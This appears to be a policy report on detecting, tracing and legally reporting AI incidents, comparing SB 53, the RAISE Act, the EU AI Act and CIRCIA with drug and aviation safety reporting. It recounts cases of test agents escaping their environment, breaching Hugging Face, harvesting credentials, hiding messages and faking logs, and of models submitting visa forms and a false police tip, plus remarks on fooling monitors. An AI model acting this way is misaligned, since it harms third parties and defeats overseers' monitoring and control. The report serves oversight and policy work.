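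Test questions need to stay secret, and so do detailed accounts of how a model carried out an attack, which could help criminals repeat it. But that does not justify hiding the testing procedure. The Information reported that the administration withheld the key documents on its testing framework despite a September agreement with the Protect Democracy Project, the nonprofit that had sued for them. The government could keep the questions classified and still publish which models it tested, who decided, what kind of risk they found and how a developer can appeal. The FAA protects manufacturers' trade secrets, yet for every certified aircraft it publishes a data sheet with the rules the design met and the limits on its use.

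## Detecting an incident and tracing it to a model

Even a strict approval system will pass some dangerous models, and models can also do harm while their developers are still testing them. Somebody then has to notice the harm, work out which model caused it and tell the people affected. In three episodes from 2026, this took from nine days to more than four months.

### Four clocks

An incident has four dates that are easy to confuse: when it happens, when someone notices it, when someone traces it to a particular model, and when the people affected hear about it. A long delay before anyone notices suggests weak monitoring. If the tracing is slow, the records are probably poor or scattered among several companies. A delay in telling people after that usually comes from procedure or reluctance. A deadline could be counted from any of these dates, and *The Incident Report Is Becoming a Building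 Block of AI Governance* (Hoefer, 2026) identifies at least three such starting points in a single false tip to the police. A legal deadline of 72 hours therefore means little until the law specifies which date starts it.

The victim of an ordinary computer break-in can often repair the damage without learning who did it. Tracing matters more when the intruder is an AI agent, because the same model may be doing the same thing elsewhere and its developer may be able to stop it everywhere. Forlini (2026) reports in *Hugging Face drops in-depth hack report, while OpenAI gives us 7 bullets* that after OpenAI recognised its own models in the breach of Hugging Face, it found that they had got into four accounts on four online services.

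### The Hugging Face breach by date

In July 2026, OpenAI models that were being tested for hacking ability left their test environment and broke into part of Hugging Face's systems, looking for answers to the test. OpenAI's technical report, published on 26 August, gives the fullest chronology. METR (2026) published an outside investigation the same day.

| Date (2026) | What happened |
|---|---|
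| About 26 May | An OpenAI team sees an agent using an improvised message board, and agents reaching the internet without permission |
| 27 June | A monitoring tool raises an alert. Responders link it to a hacking test, and on-call staff advise that the test need not stop |
| 5 July | An internal service has failed. Responders find that an intruder had gained administrator control, and take it offline |
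| 7 July | OpenAI resumes its cyber tests |
| 8 July | Agents reach the public internet |
| 11–13 July | Agents break into Hugging Face's systems |
| 16 July | Hugging Face discloses the breach without knowing whose model was behind it |
| 17 July | OpenAI contacts Hugging Face as a customer, to find out whether its own data was affected |
| 19 July | A monitoring tool alerts OpenAI to unusual activity on its internal systems |
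| 20 July | OpenAI connects its models with the breach and tells Hugging Face |
| 21 July | OpenAI discloses its models' role publicly |

OpenAI had noticed something wrong three times before the break-in. *OpenAI had warnings before its agents broke out* (Sabin, 2026) describes these as signs that the company missed or failed to act on. OpenAI did act on the last one, repairing the service and revoking the agents' credentials. But it concedes that the leaders responsible for incident response did not know about the message board or understand what it meant that agents were talking to each other. The researchers who saw the board in May and the security staff who got the alert in June each knew part of what was happening. An incident should therefore count as noticed only from when someone who can stop the activity understands what it is.

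Hugging Face was quicker. Its monitoring uses language models to pick out real threats from routine security signals, and a combination of those signals exposed the intruder. Hugging Face ended the attack two days after detecting it, according to Tom's Hardware's *OpenAI took ten days to tell Hugging Face*, which cites the Wall Street Journal. That would put the detection at about Saturday 11 July, the day the break-in began. Hugging Face's *Security incident disclosure* (2026) reports that the company has since changed its alerts so that a serious one pages a responder within minutes on any day of the week. This change suggests that an alert that weekend did not reach the on-call team as it should have.

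Hugging Face then had to analyze more than 17,000 recorded actions. It first gave the logs to leading commercial models, but their safeguards blocked much of the work because they did not distinguish a defender studying an attack from an attacker. Hugging Face then ran GLM-5.2, an open-weight Chinese model, on its own machines and finished the analysis in hours instead of the days people would have needed. It advises other companies to choose and check a model they can run themselves before an incident occurs.

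This analysis showed what the intruder had done but not who it was. On 16 July Hugging Face supposed that the attacker was using either a commercial model with its safeguards bypassed or an open-weight model without any. Both guesses assumed a human attacker, and the company reported the breach to law enforcement. (Whether OpenAI in turn had a legal duty to report depends on how each law defines an incident.)

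Comparing OpenAI's records with Hugging Face's linked the agents to the breach at Hugging Face. On 20 July, OpenAI's responders found Hugging Face credentials among files the agents had stored in an outside account, and warned the company to replace them. Hugging Face had already replaced two of them after the breach. While investigating, it had also found the name of an OpenAI server and the same outside account. The two companies had been in contact about the breach three days earlier, but OpenAI was then asking as a possible victim.

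### What the delays add up to

By OpenAI's timestamps, the agents first extracted confidential data from Hugging Face at 04:38 UTC on 11 July. The alert that led to their discovery came eight days and seven hours later, at 12:03 on 19 July. OpenAI took about one more day to trace the activity to the breach. It told Hugging Face the same day and the public a day later. The Record's *OpenAI models behind breach of Hugging Face systems, companies say* pointed out that the public announcement came five days after Hugging Face's own disclosure.

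About ten days passed before OpenAI named its models, and for eight of those days it did not know the models were involved. A stricter duty to notify would have shortened the delay by a day at most. Better handling of the earlier warnings could have prevented the breach, since the alert of 27 June came 14 days before the break-in and the sighting in May came about 46 days before it.

The incident's starting date is debatable. Hugging Face dates the attack from 9 July, and Washington Examiner's *Hugging Face says OpenAI agent was in system days before attack* reports the company's finding that the agents had been roaming the internet for over four days. Under the US agencies' definition of a control incident, which does not require an outside victim, the incident could have started in May.

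The alert on 19 July did not stop the agents either. Within three hours, agents inside OpenAI's own network had begun reading 956 stored secrets, including credentials for the company's security monitoring tool. They created another administrator account nearly five hours after the alert. Responders removed the agents' accounts in the first hours of 20 July. An agent with access to the monitoring tool might be able to stop it from detecting intrusions, so the alarm needs to run on a system that the agents' network cannot reach.

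OpenAI now has monitors that read its models' reasoning and actions, and it aims to notify staff within 30 minutes of a worrying sign. It says these monitors would have paged its security team more than a day before the breach. That claim is plausible, but it is weak evidence of how the monitors would perform in an unfamiliar incident, because OpenAI improved them after studying this one. The monitors also rely partly on the model's written reasoning, and such reasoning misled one of Anthropic's monitors that same year.

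### The visa applications and the police tip

On 9 October, Anthropic's *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (2026) described several milder cases, some involving government websites. In one, a model was supposed to fill in a practice copy of a US visa form. When the copy failed to load, Hoefer writes, the model found the real form on a State Department website and submitted it. EconoTimes' *Anthropic Revises AI Evaluations After Visa Applications, False Homicide Tip* (2026) dates one application to May and 19 to August. The department had not processed any of them.

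In the other case, on 18 July, Claude Haiku 4.5, one of Anthropic's smaller models, was assigned to invent and perform example tasks on randomly chosen web pages. One page was about an unsolved murder in Philadelphia and included a police tip form. The model wrote that it had seen someone "matching the description" near the scene, although the page contained no description. Anthropic had told the model not to log in, enter personal data or submit anything destructive, but had not ruled out filling in forms, according to Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Says Its Claude Model Sent Philadelphia Police a False Homicide Tip* (2026).

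The tip went to the police department's spam folder (Wilson, 2026, *AI-generated homicide tip to Philadelphia police went to spam folder*), and no detective followed it up. Anthropic found it in late September.

| | Hugging Face breach | Visa applications | Police tip |
|---|---|---|---|
| Happened | 11–13 July | May and August | 18 July |
| Noticed | About 11 July by the victim, 19 July by the developer | By early October | Late September |
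| Traced to a model | 20 July | At once, from the developer's own transcripts | At once, from the developer's own transcripts |
| Affected party told | 20 July | Early October | Early October |
| Time from event to telling | 9 days | At least four months for the first, at least a month for the rest | About 11 weeks |

The serious incident came to light much faster than the mild ones, partly because break-ins are easier to recognize. Scanning a network or using a stolen password sets off alarms that security teams have refined for decades. A visa application sent by an AI looks like any other, and nothing in the wording of the Philadelphia tip showed that software had written it. Neither receiving office had reason to complain, so only people with the model's transcripts could find the error.

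Anthropic held the evidence for months before anyone looked at it in the right way. If the company had caught the single visa application in May, it could have changed the test before August and probably prevented the other 19.

Anthropic says the cases it found had minimal real-world impact, and rates them as far less severe than the hacking incidents it disclosed earlier. Fortune's *After Anthropic's Claude AI submits a false tip* (2026) reports that Philadelphia's police called the delay "unacceptable" and pointed out that such cases involve real victims and grieving families. Both points are fair. The tip did no known harm because a spam filter caught it, but a more convincing one might have taken up days of detectives' time or drawn suspicion to an innocent person. Anthropic has switched off live internet access in its internal evaluations until it can confirm that its monitoring reliably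 catches such behaviour.

### How medicine looks for harm

Drug regulators also have to find harms that look like ordinary events. The FDA's older reporting system depends on doctors, patients and manufacturers to report suspected side effects. It works well for strange or dramatic reactions, but a heart attack in a man of 70 gives his doctor little reason to suspect a pill. In 2006 Lorna Hazell and Saad Shakir reviewed 37 studies of such systems and found that, in the median study, 94% of side effects went unreported.

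Congress responded to this kind of gap in 2007 by telling the FDA to build an active surveillance system, which searches for harm without waiting for reports. The system had to cover 100 million people by 2012. The resulting system, Sentinel, moved from a pilot to full operation in 2016.

Insurers and health systems in Sentinel keep their own records but convert them to a shared format. To ask a question, the FDA chooses a drug, a harm, a period after the first prescription in which to look for the harm, and a comparison group, often people who started an older drug for the same illness. A coordinating centre turns the question into a program. Each insurer or health system runs the program on its own computers and usually returns only totals, so it doesn't have to share patients' records.

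Suppose a million people have taken a new drug. The query finds 30 cases of liver failure within 60 days of the first prescription, compared with 10 in a million similar people on the older drug. The extra two cases per 100,000 users are unlikely to be due to chance. If doctors had reported 6% of the cases on the new drug, the FDA would have received about two reports, without knowing how many people had taken the drug or how many would have fallen ill anyway.

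A count of users can also ease concern raised by incident reports, though sometimes only temporarily. After the blood thinner dabigatran came on the American market in 2010, the FDA received many reports of serious bleeding. It ran a query in the Sentinel pilot, which showed that new users of dabigatran did not bleed more often than new users of warfarin, the standard drug. There were probably so many reports partly because doctors were watching a new drug closely. But this quick comparison barely adjusted for differences between the two groups of patients. A later FDA study of older patients adjusted for them and found about 28% more major bleeding in the stomach and intestines with dabigatran, but much less bleeding in the brain.

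### What an AI version would need

Sentinel works because pharmacy records show which drug each patient received and medical records show what happened next. For AI agents, the developer usually has the records of which model was used, and someone with no connection to the developer has the records of what happened next, if anyone does.

The most basic requirement is to keep logs long enough to search them. If Anthropic had deleted its transcripts after 30 days, the record of the police tip would have been gone by 17 August, more than a month before anyone looked for it. Hoefer notes that the US agencies' October practices also call for tamper-resistant logs. Anthropic's searches of its own transcripts in 2026 are the closest thing so far to a Sentinel query, and they revealed incidents that no victim had reported.

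The comparison with Sentinel is imperfect because the insurers who run its queries did not make the drugs, while an AI developer searching its transcripts is looking for its own failures. The developer also chooses the question, the search method and what to publish. An outside body could instead write the queries, have each developer run them, and check a sample of the transcripts itself. If several developers answered the same question in the same format, that body would also learn whether a fault was limited to one model.

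Outsiders also need a way to tell that an agent is acting and whose it is. Many bots already give a name when they visit a website, but any program can give a false one. A digital signature is harder to fake. The agent's operator keeps a secret key and publishes a matching public one. The operator's software signs each request with the secret key, and the website checks the signature with the public key. Cloudflare, which handles traffic for a large share of the world's websites, began supporting these signatures for bots in 2025, and OpenAI's ChatGPT agent uses them.

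Ideally, the signature would come with a run number that means nothing to the website but lets the developer find the right transcript, much as a licence plate lets the police find a car's owner. The State Department could then have rejected the visa applications automatically, and the police could have called Anthropic in July, if both had set up their websites to check signatures.

Signatures would have helped much less at Hugging Face, where the agents worked through other people's accounts and machines. A system outside the agent's control can sign everything sent by the official route, but anything the agent sends by another route will be unsigned. People who use open-weight models for crime won't sign anything either. Signatures therefore work best for identifying agents that make mistakes during ordinary work, and investigators of break-ins will still have to match records from both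 sides.

That matching would go faster if outsiders had somewhere to send what they know. The reporting address recommended in the October practices would help if it were also staffed at weekends. But it is of little use to a victim who doesn't know which developer to contact, as Hugging Face didn't on 16 July. A central desk could pass the details of an attack, such as account names, server names and times, to every large developer and ask each to search its outgoing traffic. If OpenAI had received the name of its server on 16 July, it might have recognised its agents four days sooner, before they did most of the damage to its own network. The desk would have to protect those details, because they can expose a victim's weaknesses or help a competitor.

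### Privacy and cost

People tell chatbots about their illnesses, marriages and legal troubles, and companies paste in their source code. If a developer keeps all of this for months in case someone needs to search it, thieves could steal it and police or lawyers could demand it. In 2025 a judge in the New York Times' copyright case against OpenAI ordered the company to preserve ChatGPT conversations that users had deleted, and OpenAI fought the order on privacy grounds until the obligation ended that September. Some business customers insist on contracts that require the developer to keep nothing.

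Developers could meet part of this objection by following Sentinel's design, returning totals and keeping the conversations where they are. That would not address the objection to keeping the conversations at all. But the Hugging Face breach, the visa applications and the police tip all came from developers' own tests, whose logs contain little confidential customer information. Developers could keep test logs for a year or more with little risk to anyone's privacy, and apply shorter limits to ordinary conversations. Test logs still need protection, since they may contain data that an agent took from someone else.

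The cost of a search depends mainly on how much of the log a capable model has to read. In Anthropic's largest search, a simple filter reduced 481 million transcripts to 9.2 million, about 2%, for Claude to read. If reading a transcript costs two cents, reading the filtered set would cost about $184,000, and reading all 481 million would cost $9.6 million. People then have to check the transcripts the model flags. If it flags one in 1,000 and each takes ten minutes to check, the checking would take one person about 1,500 hours, or nine months of full-time work.

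Those sums are small for a company with billions in revenue, but they would be a noticeable expense for a university or a start-up. The saving also depends on a filter designed to catch particular dangers. A filter that looks for stolen passwords and malicious code would discard a neatly completed visa application before it reached the better model.

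## What must be reported, to whom and how fast

When a developer finds out what its model did, it must decide whether to tell anyone outside the company. After OpenAI discovered that one of its agents had breached a statistics portal of Medicare, Australia's public health insurance scheme, it waited a month to tell the government and then wrote to a general public inbox. Google's Gemini hacked three companies during an outside laboratory's test, and Google told the public nearly two months later, when the Wall Street Journal asked for comment. Fischer and Presta describe both delays in *AI Goes Off Script* (2026) and note that no US federal law clearly requires companies to report such events.

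Some states and the EU require reports, but their legislators mostly had deaths and disasters in mind. The agents that got out of control in 2026 instead mostly broke into computers or misused websites, without injuring anyone.

### The rules side by side

California's SB 53 has been in force since 1 January 2026. It covers frontier developers, which for this law means anyone who has trained, or begun to train, a general-purpose model with more than 10²⁶ computing operations. They must report any "critical safety incident". The law's text, in AGORA's *California SB 53* (2025), gives that term four meanings:

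- a catastrophic risk comes true and causes harm;
- somebody steals, alters or gains access to a model's parameters without permission, and a person dies or is injured as a result;
- loss of control of a model causes death or injury;
- a model deceives its developer to get around controls or monitoring, in a way that shows a materially higher catastrophic risk, and does so outside a test designed to provoke such behaviour.

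A catastrophic risk is a foreseeable risk that a model will contribute to more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in damage, in a single incident. Only certain incidents count, such as those involving expert-level help with a biological weapon, a cyberattack without meaningful human supervision, or a model evading control.

New York's RAISE Act uses the same four meanings. Governor Kathy Hochul signed the final version on 27 March 2026, according to *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models* (2026), and it takes effect on 1 January 2027. The main difference is the deadline, which in California is 15 days from discovery. The New York State Senate's *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act* allows 72 hours from when the developer either determines that an incident has happened or knows enough to reasonably believe so. A developer therefore can't gain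 time by leaving its investigation unfinished. Illinois will also have a 72-hour limit from the start of 2027, for essentially the same events.

The EU AI Act imposes two reporting duties. Article 55 requires providers of the most capable general-purpose models to report serious incidents and possible corrective measures to the AI Office "without undue delay", as quoted in act legal's *Serious incident reporting under the EU AI Act*. Article 73 requires providers of high-risk systems, such as software that screens job applicants, to report serious incidents to national authorities, according to Latham & Watkins' *European Commission Publishes Draft Guidance on Reporting Serious AI Incidents* (2025). A 2026 amendment postponed the rules for high-risk systems until December 2027 at the earliest.

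Both articles use the same definition of a serious incident (DLA Piper, 2025). It is one that leads to a death or serious harm to health, a serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure, a breach of EU laws that protect fundamental rights, or serious harm to property or the environment. DLA Piper adds that the Act leaves many of these terms vague or undefined.

Article 55 gives no number of days, but the Code of Practice, which developers can follow voluntarily to show that they comply, does. Zhang, Kodama and colleagues (2026), in *Frontier Safety Policies for AI Emergency Preparedness in China*, cite its limits of two days for a serious disruption of critical infrastructure and five days for a serious cybersecurity breach. The Code allows ten days for a death and 15 for other serious harm. All four limits are counted from when the developer learns that its model was involved.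 Shorter limits for disruptions and breaches than for deaths make sense because a power failure or an intrusion can spread within hours, and an early report gives other people a chance to contain it.

The table also includes a White House statement and a US cybersecurity law, CIRCIA.

| Rule | Who reports | Trigger | Deadline | Recipient | Penalty | What is published |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
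| California, SB 53 | Frontier developers | Critical safety incident | 15 days; 24 hours if death or serious injury is imminent | Office of Emergency Services; for the 24-hour notice, police or another suitable authority | Up to $1 million per violation, large developers only | Anonymised yearly report from 2027 |
| New York, RAISE Act (from January 2027) | Frontier developers | Critical safety incident | 72 hours; 24 hours if death or serious injury is imminent | New office in the Department of Financial Services; for the 24-hour notice, police or another suitable authority | Up to $1 million, then up to $3 million per later violation, large developers only | Anonymised yearly report from 2028 |
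| EU, Article 55 | Providers of general-purpose models with systemic risk | Serious incident | Without undue delay; 2 to 15 days under the Code | AI Office and, where appropriate, national authorities | Up to 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher | No duty to publish |
| EU, Article 73 (from December 2027 at the earliest) | Providers of high-risk systems | Serious incident | At most 15 days; 10 for a death, 2 for critical infrastructure | National market surveillance authority | Set by national law | No duty to publish |
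| White House statement, October 2026 | AI companies | Security incidents involving their models | No fixed period reported | White House task force, which is building a reporting system | None named | Not specified |
| CIRCIA (once its final rule applies) | Critical infrastructure organisations | Substantial cyber incident or ransom payment | 72 hours; 24 hours after a ransom payment | CISA | Subpoena, then court action | Anonymised quarterly reports |

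For a company with $20 billion in yearly revenue, the EU's 3% penalty would be $600 million, compared with California's $1 million. The state penalties apply only to developers with yearly revenue above $500 million, so a smaller frontier developer must report but faces no fine under these laws if it doesn't.

The public will learn little from the state reports, because both states exempt them from public records laws. California's first annual summary, due from 1 January 2027, may also be nearly empty. At the end of November, Fischer and Presta wrote that no breakout so far had clearly met the legal definition.

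California has two other sources of information. Large developers must send the state a confidential summary of their assessments of catastrophic risk from internal use, normally every three months. Members of the public can report incidents through the portal described in Cal OES's *Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act (TFAIA)*, so a victim such as Hugging Face could file a report itself. Cal OES must review incident reports from developers but can choose whether to review those from the public.

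### The White House's demand

On 29 September 2026 the White House released its "super intelligence" executive order and an accord with AI companies. Robles (2026) reports in *White House unveils 'super intelligence' executive order and industry accord* that the vice president used the occasion to praise working with the companies instead of regulating them. Fischer and Presta list OpenAI, Anthropic, Meta, Google, xAI and Nvidia as signatories, and describe the accord as a commitment to four layers of controls and audits. President Trump has called it "morally binding", which suggests that no court could enforce it.

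Ten days later, after Anthropic told the State Department about the visa applications, the White House's AI task force, the Super Intelligence Force, said in a statement to Axios that companies must disclose and remedy security incidents involving their models. The task force called this a national security obligation, not a voluntary step. But Aydogan (2026), in *Trump administration mandates AI incident reporting after Anthropic disclosure*, notes that the statement specified no penalty or means of enforcement.

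This probably did not create a legal duty. A task force normally can't fine a company unless an act of Congress authorizes it, and seven weeks later Fischer and Presta still found no clear federal requirement. But after the June export controls, a developer would be unwise to treat the demand as optional, even if it can't tell exactly what to report or by when.

Emil Michael, a defence undersecretary and a vice chair of the task force, now has to work out those details. Stan (2026), in *Super Intelligence Force starts work with a 120-day clock*, reports that Michael will build a system to warn the government early of breaches, hacks, jailbreaks and other problems. The task force adopted its charter on 15 October and has 120 days from then, until 12 February 2027, to settle how the government should handle the technology. Its first meeting did not discuss any new laws or rules.

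State law could supply the penalty that Michael's system lacks. California's emergency office may accept a federal law, regulation or even guidance document in place of its own reporting duty, if it is at least as strict and aims to reduce catastrophic risk. A developer that chooses the federal standard then breaks California law if it fails to follow that standard. New York has a similar provision but would still require a copy of each report. The federal government would first have to publish a definition and a deadline that the states can compare with their own.

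### The cybersecurity comparison

Congress passed the Cyber Incident Reporting for Critical Infrastructure Act (CIRCIA) in 2022. It requires organisations in sectors such as power, water and health care to tell CISA about a substantial cyber incident within 72 hours of reasonably believing it has happened. They must report a ransom payment within 24 hours of making it. A victim can report a payment with little investigation, and the authorities have the best chance of tracing the money if they start early.

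CIRCIA requires the victim to report an incident, while the state AI laws and Article 55 require a report from the developer, whose own model may have caused the harm. Neither kind of law by itself provides for matching the victim's records with the developer's, which is how OpenAI's agents were linked to the Hugging Face breach.

Reporting under CIRCIA becomes mandatory only when CISA's final rule takes effect. CISA proposed a rule in April 2024, missed the October 2025 deadline to finalise it, and moved its target to May 2026. Much of the dispute was about scope. CISA estimated that the proposal would cover more than 300,000 organisations and produce more than 200,000 reports by 2033. Industry groups and some members of Congress objected that this was far broader than the law was meant to be. Michael will face the same dispute if his system is to cover every jailbreak.

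### Two incidents under each rule

The next table applies the rules to the Hugging Face breach and to the 20 visa applications that an Anthropic model submitted during tests.

| Rule | Hugging Face breach | Visa applications |
|---|---|---|
| SB 53 | Not reportable, according to state officials | Not reportable |
| RAISE Act | Same definition, but not yet in force | Same definition, but not yet in force |
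| Article 55 | OpenAI reported it; lawyers disagree on whether it had to | Almost certainly not reportable |
| Article 73 | Not a high-risk system | Not a high-risk system |
| White House statement | Reportable if it happened now | Reportable |
| CIRCIA | Possibly reportable by Hugging Face, once the rule applies | Not reportable, as the model compromised no system |

At a hearing on 10 August, Jonathan Snow of the Governor's Office of Emergency Services said the breach "did not meet the threshold" for a report, according to Mission Local. The office later said SB 53 is not meant to cover every cybersecurity incident at an AI company.

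Under three of the law's four meanings, the state's position is easy to defend, since nobody was hurt and the damage was far less than $1 billion. Its case is weaker under the meaning that covers deception, which requires no injury. Mission Local reports, citing METR's investigation, that the agents left one another secret messages and faked parts of their activity logs. OpenAI was testing their ability to hack, not their willingness to deceive the company, so the exception for tests designed to provoke deception may not apply. If it doesn't, much depends on whether the deception showed a "materially increased catastrophic risk", which the law provides no way to measure. Snow gave his answer 16 days before OpenAI and METR published their findings.

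Scott Wiener, the state senator who wrote SB 53, believes his earlier bill, SB 1047, would have covered the breach. OpenAI opposed SB 1047, and Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed it in 2024. OpenAI has since called for SB 53 to be strengthened.

OpenAI reported the breach to the EU AI Office, but it may not have had to. One doubt is whether the breach was severe enough, since Fischer and Presta argue that it caused none of the harms in the Act's definition of a serious incident. The Commission's guidelines count cybersecurity breaches as serious incidents, but the guidelines aren't binding. In *The EU AI Act Mandates AI Incident Reporting*, Bastians and Herbosch (2026) conclude that this breach was reportable and warn that future ones may not be.

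It is also unclear whether the Act covers the model involved. Article 55's duties begin when a developer places a model on the market, as The Next Web's *OpenAI says earlier signals could have prevented the Hugging Face breach* points out. OpenAI says the main driver of the intrusion was an internal research model it had never released. If the Act doesn't cover such models, developers have no duty to report what happens during early testing, when they know least about how a model behaves.

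The AI Office nonetheless found the documents that OpenAI and Anthropic had volunteered insufficient and sent both companies requests for information, according to Bot Mutiny's *EU AI Office Questions OpenAI, Anthropic* (2026), which relays a Euronews report. If these are formal requests under the Act, the Commission can fine a company for an incomplete or misleading answer. The requests may therefore produce more information than the original notice did.

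OpenAI has been less willing to report less serious events. Euractiv's *OpenAI n'a pas signalé un incident de sécurité* quotes a Commission spokesperson confirming that the company filed no report about its agents' activity on RubyGems, an online registry of software. Euractiv adds that OpenAI also did not report the German-language website that its agents had used as a message board. Ten days earlier, Hennis (2026) had written in *OpenAI Filed A Serious Incident Report It May Not Have Owed* that OpenAI did report the website. Euractiv's account is later and probably more reliable. It suggests that OpenAI interprets the duty to report narrowly, which the vague definition allows.

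### Where to set the threshold

If the reporting threshold is too high, the authority hears only about disasters, when a warning is no longer useful. If it is too low, officials may overlook important reports among thousands of trivial ones.

Suppose that agents exceed their limits 20,000 times a year across all developers, that 40 of these events are early warnings of something dangerous, and that an official needs four hours to assess each report. If developers report every event, the authority needs about 47 full-time staff, and only one report in 500 is a warning. If they report only deaths and injuries, the authority may hear about none of the 40 warnings. If they instead report every case in which an agent acted on an outside system without permission, and this rule covers 30 of the 40 warnings and 2% of the other events, the authority gets about 430 reports a year. One person can assess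 that many, and about one in 14 is a warning.

These numbers are invented, but they show why a reporting rule should be based on what the agent did, not only on how much harm followed. Harm depends partly on luck, as when the false police tip ended up in a spam folder. The US agencies' voluntary definition of a control incident already works this way.

GovAI's *Improving Frontier AI Incident Reporting Regimes* recommends that governments extend mandatory reporting to near misses and to incidents during training, evaluation and internal use. *Designing Incident Reporting Systems for Harms from General-Purpose AI* (2025) also counts near misses as incidents. It lists several uses for the reports, including discovering new risks and helping insurers estimate them. A register of catastrophes alone would give insurers little help. According to Hennis, the EU's Code of Practice mentions near misses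 three times, but only as something for developers to consider in their own safety planning.

Not every near miss needs a report within 72 hours. American drug makers must report serious and unexpected side effects to the FDA within 15 days, but they send most others in periodic batches. China's guidance for generative AI services takes a step in this direction by grading incidents into four levels of severity, as Zhang and colleagues describe. California could require the summaries that large developers already send every three months to include the number of control incidents and near misses, with a short account of the worst.

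A lower threshold can also give companies a reason to look less carefully, if every near miss they find leads to paperwork and possible legal trouble. Anthropic found the visa applications by searching its own transcripts, and a rule that made it regret the search would be counterproductive. Reporting in periodic batches reduces the paperwork but not the legal risk.

### Who the rules miss

Both state laws use the computing power spent on training to determine which models they cover. A developer can therefore tell in advance whether the law will apply, but computing power is an imperfect guide to danger. The Carnegie Endowment (2025) pointed out that SB 53's threshold would not cover the latest models from the Chinese company DeepSeek, although the US testing centre had found them far more vulnerable to hijacking and jailbreaking than similar American models. As training becomes more efficient,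 models below the threshold will also be able to do things that once required a model above it. California's Department of Technology must review the definitions every year, starting by January 2027.

Matias and Zhang (2026), in *Incident Reporting Beyond Frontier Models*, argue that no computing threshold can deal properly with agents. They would judge risk by how independently a system acts, where people use it and which tools it has. They cite University of Toronto researchers who showed in June 2026 that publicly available models running on local machines could power a computer worm that adapts as it spreads. Since nobody tracks the copies of an open-weight model, requiring its developer to report incidents would probably not get such an attack reported.

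Both laws impose duties only on model developers, as CSIS's *Toward a Federal Framework* notes, so businesses that deploy agents are also outside them. Suppose an online shop gives an agent built on an open-weight model access to its payment system, and the agent charges thousands of customers for things they didn't order. Neither SB 53 nor the RAISE Act would require a report, because the shop is not a frontier developer and the model's developer doesn't know about the charges. Consumer law may help the customers get refunds, but no AI authority would learn that an agent had caused the problem, or that other shops using the same software were at risk.

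The EU Act goes further for high-risk systems. A business that uses one must report a serious incident to the provider and the national authority. But the Act classes only certain uses as high-risk, and the online shop's use of its agent probably isn't one of them.

Extending the duty to report to every business that uses an agent could bring back the flood of reports. Matias and Zhang write that people had deployed and downloaded hundreds of thousands of agent tools by early 2026. Most small firms that use them have nobody who could tell a control incident from an ordinary software fault.

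American rules for medical devices offer a workable compromise. If a device may have caused a death, the hospital must report it to both the FDA and the manufacturer. If the device may have caused a serious injury, the hospital reports it only to the manufacturer, which must then tell the FDA, or directly to the FDA if it doesn't know who made the device. Under a similar rule for AI, businesses would send most reports only to the company that supplies their agent, and would send the gravest to the government as well. Businesses that run an open-weight model themselves have no such supplier and would need to report directly to the government.

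## Confidential reporting and protection for those who report

A legal duty to report works poorly for near misses, because often only the people involved know that one happened. Aviation learned this from the crash of TWA Flight 514 on 1 December 1974. The crew misunderstood an air traffic control clearance while approaching Dulles airport, near Washington, descended too early and hit a mountaintop, killing everyone on board. Six weeks earlier, another airline's crew had made the same mistake in the same place and narrowly missed the mountain. That airline told its own pilots, but there was no system for warning pilots at other airlines, according to NASA's *50 Years of Turning Safety Reports Into Safer Skies* (2026).

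### How a pilot reports to NASA

The FAA started a voluntary reporting programme in 1975. It soon arranged for NASA to receive the reports, because it expected people to be more open with an organisation that doesn't enforce aviation rules. The resulting Aviation Safety Reporting System opened in April 1976.

Suppose a pilot misreads an instruction and climbs above her assigned altitude. She reports it on a NASA form, with her name and contact details on a strip at the top. Two analysts read the report within five working days, looking for urgent hazards and for other reports of the same event. They may phone her for details. NASA then returns the dated strip as proof that she reported, removes anything else that could identify her, and destroys the original report, according to NASA's *ASRS Program Briefing*. The analysts are pilots and retired controllers and mechanics, and NASA doesn't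 let them also work for the FAA or an airline.

If a report reveals a hazard, NASA sends an alert, without names, to whoever can fix it, but can't order them to do so. After one alert in 2023, Los Angeles airport agreed to enlarge and move a painted X so that crews would not mistake the pavement for an active taxiway.

In return for reporting, the pilot gets limited immunity. FAA's *Aviation Safety Reporting Program* (2021) promises that the agency will not ask NASA for her report or use it to punish her. The FAA may still learn of the mistake in another way, such as from radar, and find that she broke a rule. But it will not fine her or suspend her licence if she meets four conditions:

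- the violation was inadvertent;
- it involved no crime, no accident and no sign that she is unqualified to fly;
- the FAA has not found her in violation of its rules in the previous five years;
- she sent the report within 10 days of the violation, or of when she knew or should have known about it.

NASA passes reports of crimes and accidents to the authorities with the names still on them. Many controllers get their protection from a separate FAA programme, the Air Traffic Safety Action Program.

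NASA now generally receives more than 10,000 reports a month and has received over 2.3 million in total. It has issued more than 8,150 alerts, about one for every 280 reports.

The number of reports doesn't measure how safe flying is, because people choose whether to report. Reports fell by 39% in 2020, from 107,879 to 65,656, almost certainly because the pandemic grounded so many flights. A sudden rise at one airport might mean that it had become more dangerous, or only that a union had reminded its members to file. Someone who fears a penalty also has more reason to report than someone who merely saw a mistake, and nobody can report a close call they didn't notice. The reports are useful for identifying hazards and learning how they looked from the cockpit, but measuring how often those hazards occur requires other data.

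### The close approaches at Reagan airport

Washington's Reagan National Airport had plenty of other data. On 29 January 2025 an Army helicopter and a regional jet operating for American Airlines collided there, killing all 67 people on the two aircraft. The helicopter was on a route that crossed the approach to a runway. Even at the permitted 200 feet, a helicopter over the shoreline would have been only about 75 feet below a landing aeroplane.

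The National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB), which investigates accidents, found a long record of close approaches between aeroplanes and helicopters near Ronald Reagan Washington National Airport. The figures below come from the NTSB's *Deconflict Airplane and Helicopter Traffic in the Vicinity of Ronald Reagan Washington* (2025) and the final analysis in Homendy (2026), *On The NTSB Final Report on the DCA Midair Collision*.

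| Record | Period | Number |
|---|---|---|
| Tracked approaches within 1 nautical mile sideways and 400 feet vertically | October 2021 to December 2024 | 15,214 |
| Tracked approaches within 1,500 feet sideways and 200 feet vertically | October 2021 to December 2024 | 85 |
| Close calls in airline pilots' voluntary reports | February 2020 to October 2024 | 85 |
| Reports from an automated risk detection system | June 2022 to May 2025 | 874, none classed as a near collision |

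The two counts of 85 are separate. The first row works out to about 390 approaches a month, while airline pilots reported about 18 close calls a year. Many of the approaches probably seemed routine, because controllers at Reagan often let helicopter pilots keep clear of aircraft they could see, so the gap doesn't mean that pilots hid thousands of emergencies. But a route that produced 13 such approaches a day should have been reviewed, whether or not anyone complained.

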